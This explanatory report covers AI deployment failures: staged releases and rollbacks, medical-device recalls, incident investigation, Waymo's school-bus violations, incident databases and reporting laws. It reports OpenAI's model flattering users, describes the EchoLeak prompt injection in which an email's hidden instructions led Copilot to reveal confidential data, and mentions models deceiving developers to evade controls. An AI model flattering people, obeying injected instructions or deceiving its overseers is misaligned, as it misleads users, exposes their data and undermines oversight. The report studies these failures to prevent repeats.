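This failure was also easier to foresee than the pharmacy's. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, because the company could have measured sycophancy but was not doing so.

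The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, because testers often have vague doubts about a new version, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. A better response is to turn the doubt into a test. For example, a tester who finds the model too agreeable could write 100 messages from people with bad business plans and count how often each version praises the plan. This takes a day or two, and it would have given OpenAI a number to compare with the approval ratings.

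OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, to announce small updates and list their known limitations, and in some cases to run an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model early. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence of how well the new procedure works.

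### When rollback is slow

OpenAI could roll back quickly because it noticed the problem within days and still had the previous version. Microsoft had a much harder time in November 2026. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 12 November customers around the world lost access to services including Exchange email and the AI assistant Copilot. An ordinary software defect in the servers that direct traffic to these services caused the outage.

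Microsoft had introduced the defect in a fix for those same servers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the fix began rolling out in July and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests, which imitate heavy traffic, had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, but the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

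According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three at once. A staged release tests software only under the conditions that occur during the release, and these three had not occurred together.

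By November, the usual ways of reversing a change no longer worked quickly. Microsoft's engineers had to build a new update that restored the old code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server, including two restarts. iTnews reports that waiting traffic also overloaded servers as soon as they came back online. Microsoft declared the incident over on 14 November.

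Teams can make a late rollback easier by giving each risky change its own off switch and testing the switch regularly. They also need to consider what data the new version has saved. If the pharmacy's faulty parser had written the wrong dose of 15 mg into patients' records, the old parser would still read 15 mg after a rollback.

### Repairs also need stages

A repair is also a new version and can contain a new defect. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) examined a series of outages in the United States that same month. AI models had been finding security flaws quickly, and organisations were hurrying to install patches, small updates that close such flaws. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Fortune that badly implemented patches were linked to outages at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency.

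Rushed patches for AI-discovered flaws are a plausible cause of several of the outages, but the public evidence is thin and does not establish that they caused every one. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, who described separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes". JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. A nationwide halt to flights followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which was not a security patch. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC that nobody had fully explained the outages.

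Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has published a clearer example. In December 2025 it was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious security flaw. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a separate configuration system that did not release changes gradually. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of the company's web traffic.

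Cloudflare's engineers had released the change that looked risky in stages, but sent the one that looked harmless to every server at once. The company has since built a system that, by default, releases configuration changes gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. AI developers could do the same for changes to a model's standing instructions, which they can make in minutes without touching the code.

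The main argument against staging a security patch is that attackers can use the flaw while defenders wait. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive who says emergency patches often go in within hours and without full testing. It also reports that about 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Organisations could patch those first and take more time over the rest, although attackers may already be exploiting some of the rest undetected.

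People in the industry disagree about whether the disruption is avoidable. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, who calls the disruption a failure of implementation because the person approving a patch doesn't see which other systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers it a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. Even an urgent patch can go to 1% of servers for ten minutes first, which is long enough to reveal a defect that causes immediate errors, but not one like Microsoft's.

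### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best public records of problems that emerge after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 AI devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database. There were 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43.4% of those recalls came within a year of the FDA clearing the device for sale. That was about twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the same main route, which does not require a prospective human trial.

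The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices. After one year, 96.6% of the devices had not had a recall. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one device could contribute many recalls. Some devices had been on sale for only a short time when the study ended in November 2024, so they could have had early recalls but not late ones, which makes the early share look larger.

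A recall doesn't prove that the AI was at fault either. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from the AI, a sensor or some other part. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. The study may also have missed some software repairs, because it counted only updates that the manufacturer had labelled a recall.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, counting each once. Of these, 43 were recalled, and half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. Among software-only products, 2.1% were recalled, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment. This suggests that many of the problems come from the hardware or the way it works with the software.

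The most frequently reported problems were with how people used the devices. These affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, slightly more than problems with how the software operated. A laboratory test can easily miss usage problems if the testers use the device exactly as its makers intended.

Collecting more clinical evidence before release may reduce recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues provide weaker support. They estimated a 39% higher risk of recall for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but plausible values ranged from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that run good trials may also build better devices, which could explain some of the difference in recalls.

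### The dispute over learning by release

Developers often argue that they have to release a system to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI says it can't predict every problem and that real use helps it spot subtle ones, such as changes in tone. The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI noticed that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and tests based on the earlier use would have missed the new risk. Delaying a release can also cause harm, since patients may go without a useful device and a known security flaw may stay open.

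The objection is that the developer gains the knowledge while users bear the risk, often without agreeing to it. OpenAI expected the changes in its April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and users could hardly have consented to test a change they didn't know about. An alpha phase for volunteers would meet part of this objection, but volunteers may be unusually keen on the product and slower to complain about a flattering model. They also can't consent for other people, such as a colleague who receives an angry message the model encouraged.

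Some harm is also permanent. Reuters investigated TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The company that now owns the system says there is no credible evidence of a link.

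FDA reports can be incomplete and do not establish causes. The totals also don't include how many operations surgeons performed with each version, so we can't conclude from them that the AI made the device more dangerous. But if the allegations are true, restoring the old software would protect later patients without undoing the harm to the two who had strokes.

The case for learning by release is therefore stronger for some systems than for others:

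| Condition | Favours learning from release | Favours more evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Minor and reversible | Serious or permanent |
| Detection | Failures show within hours | Failures may stay hidden for months |
| Rollback | Quick, and already tested | Slow or impossible |
| People at risk | They know about the trial and can refuse | They don't know, or have no alternative |
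| Other sources of evidence | Only real use would reveal the problem | Old records or simulations would reveal it |

Regulators can also choose something between a full release and a ban. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Ren and colleagues mention introducing devices that lack good evidence in a controlled way, with closer monitoring.

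The pharmacy can handle opening hours and doses differently. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, a patient wastes a journey and complains, so a staged release is a reasonable way to find such errors. Doses meet nearly every condition in the right-hand column. The pharmacy can find the parser's defect by checking old records or running the new version in shadow, and have a pharmacist confirm each dose until then.

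## Investigating an incident and repairing the whole class of defect

Rolling back a faulty version can stop further harm, but the team still has to find out what went wrong, who has already received a wrong answer and whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Suppose a patient calls the pharmacy because the assistant told her to take 15 mg of a drug, but the dose on her bottle's label is 1.5 mg.

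### From the first report to the postmortem

The pharmacy should contain the failure before anyone tries to explain it. It can send every question about doses to a pharmacist while the assistant goes on answering questions about opening hours. Waymo did something similar with its robotaxis in 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping. The report says that by 20 April, while still developing a repair, Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps.

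Next, the team saves the evidence before a repair or a routine deletion destroys it. The team needs the supplier's original record, the parser's output, the assistant's answer, the time of the conversation and the version of each component.

An engineer can then reconstruct the sequence and look for the first wrong value. The record contains 1.5 mg and the parser's output is 15 mg, so the parser introduced the error. Running the same record through the same version should produce 15 mg again. If it doesn't, the team has missed something, such as a setting that someone has since changed.

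Once the engineer has repaired the parser, the team can find other affected patients by running the old and new versions on every saved record and listing the differences. There should be about 75 differences if the defect was active for 30 days. The team also looks for the same mistake in the other suppliers' formats and in other programs that use the parser, such as one that sends reminders, and then adds a regression test.

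The last step is to write a postmortem. A useful one covers what happened and when, who was harmed, how the team found out, what contributed to the incident, and what will change, with a named person and a date for each change. After a few months, somebody should check that the changes were made and worked.

### Root causes and blame

Many companies ask investigators for the "root cause" of an incident. At the pharmacy, the obvious answer is that the parser dropped a decimal point. But the wrong dose reached the patient only because other things had gone wrong too, and an investigator who stops at the parser will leave them in place. Ezell and colleagues point to a scheme from aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels. Here it is with invented findings from the pharmacy:

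| Level | Finding at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Nobody owned the parser |
| Unsafe supervision | A manager approved the release without asking which formats the tests covered |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The engineer had no sample of one supplier's format |
| Unsafe acts | The engineer wrote code that drops the decimal point in that format |

A change at any of these levels could have prevented the wrong dose. Which finding becomes the "root" depends mostly on when the investigator stops asking why. A long list of factors isn't much help either, so for each one the team should ask whether removing it would have prevented the failure or reduced the harm, and whether anyone in the organization has the power to change it.

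Many software companies write "blameless" postmortems. The investigators assume that people made reasonable decisions with the information they had, and ask why each decision seemed right at the time. This helps counter hindsight bias. It also helps investigators get a full account, because engineers who expect punishment may leave out the detail that explains the failure.

A blameless postmortem still describes decisions. For example, it might state that the manager approved the parser after 200 tests had passed and that the release checklist didn't mention record formats. A sentence such as "an issue arose in data processing" avoids blame but is too vague to be useful. The practice doesn't protect a person who knowingly concealed a danger, or excuse the pharmacy from telling its patients what happened.

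### Incidents involving AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply the idea of a chain of causes to AI agents. They divide the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from the way developers trained and built the agent.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or false information on a web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

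They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or fail to understand that subscribers must be billed regularly. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or choose the right plan but forget to handle errors.

They also analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported and Microsoft repaired. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was that the surrounding code didn't filter out the instructions, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors might need different repairs, and the public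 evidence cannot show which one occurred.

To settle such questions, investigators need activity logs for every component. At the pharmacy, the model's log would show 15 mg going in and coming out, which looks correct. Only the parser's log would show 1.5 mg going in. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and the software around it, settings such as the random seed, and a log of what changed in each version. For tools, they need the agent's requests, the responses and any errors. An agent's written reasoning can help, though it doesn't always reflect how the agent reached its decision.

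Logs contain private information, so companies often delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers could arrange to have nothing stored. If a defect goes unnoticed for three months, most of the evidence may be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, which at the pharmacy would include every conversation about a dose.

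### Inferring causes from public reports

Outsiders investigating an incident usually don't have the system's logs. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, propose a way to infer technical causes from the reports in the AI Incident Database. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed.

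An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, because the reports nearly always reveal it. The annotator looks up which methods were used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and combines this with expert knowledge to infer the likely method. Earlier incidents with similar goals and methods suggest likely causes of failure. The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports and marks it "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is a good candidate with weaker evidence.

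Pittaras and McGregor marked 51% of the labels as only potential in the first 41 incidents they annotated. They listed an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, but the actual number may be lower because some of the labels may be competing explanations of the same failure.

The pharmacy's defect would probably mislead an annotator using this method. A newspaper might report that an AI assistant told a patient to take ten times the right dose. The annotator would find earlier incidents in which language models had invented facts, and might reasonably list invention as a potential cause. That would be wrong, because the model repeated the dose it received. Later annotators who relied on the label could make the same mistake about other incidents. Marking each cause as known or potential limits the damage, since a researcher can count only the known causes or recheck the potential ones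 when better evidence appears.

### Repairing the case, the class and the practice

At the pharmacy, an engineer can fix how the parser reads one supplier's format. This resolves the case the patient reported, but it doesn't help with another supplier that writes "1,5 mg" with a comma, or with a future format in which the parser confuses micrograms with milligrams.

To repair the whole class of defect, the pharmacy can add separate code that finds every dose in the original record and compares it with the parser's output before the assistant answers. If the number or the unit differs, the assistant withholds the dose and refers the patient to a pharmacist. Unlike a range check, this would catch a wrong dose of 15 mg even if some patients take that amount of the drug.

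Like any differential test, the new check needs its own code and can't detect a dose that was already wrong in the supplier's record, so the range check is still worth having. The new check will also raise some false alarms. If it wrongly stopped 1 conversation in 1,000, pharmacists would have about 50 extra conversations a day.

To repair the practice, the pharmacy has to ask why nobody owned the parser. Perhaps a contractor wrote it, and the records team and the AI team each thought the other owned it. The pharmacy could make one person responsible for it and require that person's approval before accepting records in a new format. Without an owner, the new check might not last, because someone tired of the false alarms could turn it off.

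### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its flashing lights and stop signs. Waymo's robotaxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and said the older feature had not caused the problem before the August release.

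Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed an urgent repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair.

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) could check independently whether the repair worked because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, since some of the cars may not have received it yet. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*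 (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the installation was complete.

That month, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, the total was 24.

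One of the January violations happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

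A blameless investigation would examine what the worker could see, how much time they had to answer, and why one mistaken reply was enough to move the car. The November repair dealt with cases where the software classified the car as blocking a bus, so it would not have helped here. To repair the whole class of defect, Waymo needed to prevent its cars from passing a stopped school bus for any reason, including bad advice from a person.

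Earlier evidence suggested more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August software, but the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

Waymo could also have contained the problem without understanding it. The district asked it to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon on school days. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. The company's chief safety officer replied that there had been no collisions and that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week, and did so better than human drivers. Human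 drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses more than 7,000 times a year, but they far outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also demanded the software version and video for each incident, any exchange with a remote worker, an explanation of the car's decision, and every relevant software change since March 2020. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Few outside investigators of AI incidents have comparable powers.

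In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA must know of incidents beyond Austin's public count up to January, because 19 of the 24 violations in that count came before 20 November. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The update may have corrected the original fault, but the cars continued to pass school buses after it.

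Waymo may have had a similar problem with roadworks. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving earlier in 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes another recall after 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes in October and November. If that account is right, Waymo returned to freeways before its cars could handle closures reliably.

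### Company postmortems in 2026

AI and cloud companies also published accounts of their own failures in 2026. Anthropic explained the faults in Claude Code and disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors. Microsoft explained its worldwide outage in November. The three failures involved changes or settings outside the AI model: respectively, a change to save money, a misplaced flag and a server update.

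Incomplete testing contributed to at least two of the three failures. Neither Anthropic's tests of Claude Code nor Microsoft's load tests fully covered the conditions in which the faults appeared. Evidence was also missing, because the flag that disabled Anthropic's filters disabled the logging too. These similarities are suggestive, but three accounts are a small sample, and companies can choose which failures to explain in public.

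Removing the line that limited Claude Code's answers to 100 words repaired one case. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the model's standing instructions, which addresses the practice that let the line through. Those tests would not necessarily catch another fault like the one in Claude Code's memory, which was in ordinary code rather than in those instructions.

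Outsiders can check very little of this. Customers can see whether Claude Code gets worse again and can count Microsoft's outages, but they can't check whether Anthropic runs the tests it promised or inspect Microsoft's load tests. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers' own investigations are mostly private and follow no common standard, without outside validation. Austin's school district was in a much better position because it owned the cameras and could keep counting incidents after Waymo announced its repair.

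A company could make its promises easier to check by publishing the regression test for each repaired defect, where this wouldn't help attackers, and the results for every new version. For changes it can't publish, such as those to security filters, it could let an independent auditor inspect the change logs and repeat the tests.

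## Sharing incident records to prevent repeats

A postmortem mainly helps the company that writes it. If two pharmacies accept records from the same supplier, one could repeat the other's mistake unless somebody tells it what happened. Aviation and computer security have shared records of failures for decades, and several groups are trying to do the same for AI.

### From a report to a design change

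An incident record prevents a repeat only if somebody notices and reports the failure, and an editor writes an entry and classifies it so that others can search for it. A developer elsewhere must then find the entry and change a design or add a test because of it.

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, shows how this might work through examples in which imagined people learn from real incidents. In one, the risk officer of a social network about to launch automatic translation searches an incident database for "translate". The officer finds a case in which software turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested him. Nobody could rule out such errors at the time, but the officer learns that a label saying "machine translation" reduces the risk. In another, a self-driving car engineer reads about a Chinese system that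 publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after a camera captured her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer adds pictures of people to the safety tests, which would also have exposed the fault in Arnold and Toner's imaginary taxis.

At the hypothetical pharmacy, any of the four steps could fail. Most patients wouldn't notice the wrong dose, and those who did would probably tell only the pharmacy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll of consumers who had reported product problems. Of these, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

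If a newspaper did report the incident, the resulting entry might record only that a chatbot gave bad medical advice. An engineer at the second pharmacy would not find it by searching for "decimal point" or "record format". The engineer might find it by searching for "wrong dose", but then assume that the second pharmacy's language model was better and not check the parser.

If each step succeeded half the time, only about 6% of failures would lead to a change at another company. Making any one step certain would raise the figure to 12.5%, so a better database cannot make up for missing reports or for developers who never search it.

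### The AI Incident Database

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018 with the help of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profit groups. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

McGregor's models for the AI Incident Database were the American database of aviation accidents, which combines flight data with expert investigations, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known security flaw a number. With a shared number, two companies can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and other groups can add severity scores and analysis. The AI Incident Database likewise numbers each incident, attaches the published reports about it and lets outside groups add their own classifications.

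The database defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Because the event need only be alleged, editors can add it before anyone has proved what caused it. Near harm covers cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. If a patient noticed the 15 mg dose and phoned the pharmacy, that would also count as an incident, although this report has so far called such a case a near miss.

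Some reports describe a danger that isn't yet known to have harmed anyone. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed calling these "issues". The editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but no report of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. Under the old rules, the reports had to wait in a queue. The new category let the editors record them, much as flaw reports let people warn of a defect before it does harm.

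They also introduced the "variant", an event that has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same AI system and does similar harm. If all 75 wrong doses from the pharmacy's first month were discovered, editors could record one incident and 74 variants. This would save them from writing 75 entries and keep one defect from dominating the database.

Most of the material in AI incident databases comes from the popular press, so it often lacks technical detail. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe reports of self-driving car accidents that group several crashes together without distinguishing them. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the information people need to learn from a failure, and that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than the companies that built the systems.

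Classification is also incomplete. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents. Analysts had classified 214 of them by type of harm and 188 by technical cause, using Pittaras and McGregor's method. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reported that no scheme yet covered the whole database. A developer who filtered the entries by cause would miss most of them.

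Some harms are hard to divide into separate entries. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and editors could reasonably record this as one incident or thousands. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm, and that the harm continued after the accusations, as many children went into foster care.

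### Why a rising count does not measure rising harm

The database has grown quickly:

| Date | Incidents | Reports about them |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not stated | More than 1,000 |
| 2022 | More than 300 | More than 2,000 |
| 2024 | More than 750 | More than 3,000 |
| September 2026 | Numbered up to 1,697 | Numbered up to 7,977 |

The last row lists the highest identification numbers on the AI Incident Database's page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. These may differ from the number of entries.

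Recorded incidents have risen more than fivefold since 2022, but the harm done by AI may not have risen as much. Some new entries describe old events. In September 2026, editors added the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police officer who had used licence-plate readers to follow his wife, and a 2024 knife attack in Zürich. The total also depends on how many people submit reports, which the database encourages with a public leaderboard. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI.

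Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI had become more dangerous for each user. If the pharmacy doubled its conversations to 100,000 a day without repairing the parser, the wrong doses would double to five a day, but the risk in each conversation would stay the same. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how often people use a system, and companies rarely publish this.

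The database also includes many events that have little to do with software defects. Of the five incidents on its front page in late September 2026, four concerned people who had allegedly used technology to stalk, humiliate or attack somebody. Only the fifth resembled the pharmacy's case. An AI note-taking program had reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record. Five entries are too few to represent the whole collection, but system failures were also a minority of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' larger comparison.

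### The OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor uses software to find and classify online news stories about AI incidents, whereas human editors maintain the AI Incident Database. Both depend heavily on the press, so they can miss the same failures when the press doesn't cover them.

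The two projects also define an incident differently. The OECD requires actual harm, which can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could have led to harm a hazard. The case of the patient who noticed the wrong dose and telephoned would be an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. Researchers therefore can't simply combine the two collections or compare their totals. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which would remove part of the difference.

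### Legal duties to report

Public databases accept incident reports from anyone, but companies don't have to submit them. Three recent laws require some developers to report incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringements | Originally 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
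| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", defined as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. At the pharmacy, this would mean keeping a copy of the faulty parser.

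Amendments to the EU's AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they postpone most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its own start date is less certain. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report until the rules for those systems take effect.

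The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, also redirect certain reports from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. This covers many high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that form part of very large online platforms. Separate duties for general-purpose models were not postponed, and the National Law Review notes that providers of the largest models still have reporting obligations. Companies can prepare using the guidance and report form for Article 73 that the European Commission drafted before the delay.

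California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to have occurred: unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier version that referred to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

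Few ordinary defects would meet these thresholds. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 made answers worse, but the company reported no deaths or injuries from them. The pharmacy is not a frontier developer, so the California and New York laws would not require it to report anything. In the EU, it might have to report a patient's death if its assistant counted as high-risk, but it would not have to report the case of the patient who noticed the mistake.

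Most near misses therefore fall outside the laws, although they may be the most plentiful evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries have such systems.

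Requiring a report for every near miss would lead to many repetitive reports. The pharmacy's defect produces 2.5 wrong doses a day, and an agency would learn little from the second month's reports that it hadn't learned from the first month's. A rule could instead require one report per defect, with an estimate of how often it caused an error.

### Liability and the case for compulsory reporting

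Companies usually know much more about their failures than journalists do. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why they rarely share this knowledge. A person who sues over a dangerous product has to show harm, and a detailed account of an incident can provide the evidence. American courts can make the company hand over its internal records. A postmortem that says "we knew the tests did not cover this format" may therefore help the plaintiff's lawyer as well as engineers.

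The risk has become more serious. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. McGregor also points to a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and to a growing number of product liability cases against OpenAI. He thinks the companies that can best explain failures are now the most reluctant to write them down.

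Many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to also gather information about incidents internally. Their lawyers would then turn each incident into engineering requirements, worded to avoid increasing the company's liability. At the pharmacy, a requirement might be "Compare every dose with the original record", with no description of the patient who received the wrong dose.

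This could reduce repeats inside one company, but it does little for the second pharmacy unless the first shares the requirement. Even then, an engineer who doesn't know that the requirement came from a missing decimal point may think the extra check wastes time and remove it. The arrangement could also leave injured patients with less evidence of what happened to them.

McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because officials and companies already have ways of sharing security information and disagree less about its value. He welcomes H.R. 9333, the bill on flaw reporting introduced in June, because it begins with definitions and voluntary reporting. His approach has a better chance of becoming law than a demand for every company's accident records. But a system limited to security incidents would not cover the defect in the pharmacy's parser, which involved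 no attack.

The case for compulsory reporting is that companies may never volunteer the most damaging facts. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies were more careful when they knew they might have to report a breach. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

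These results show that a reporting duty can reduce harm, though not necessarily by helping companies learn from one another. They also show how much the duty's wording matters. Carmakers exploited unclear American rules by denying that defects existed or affected safety. In one case, a manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the exact problem investigators had identified.

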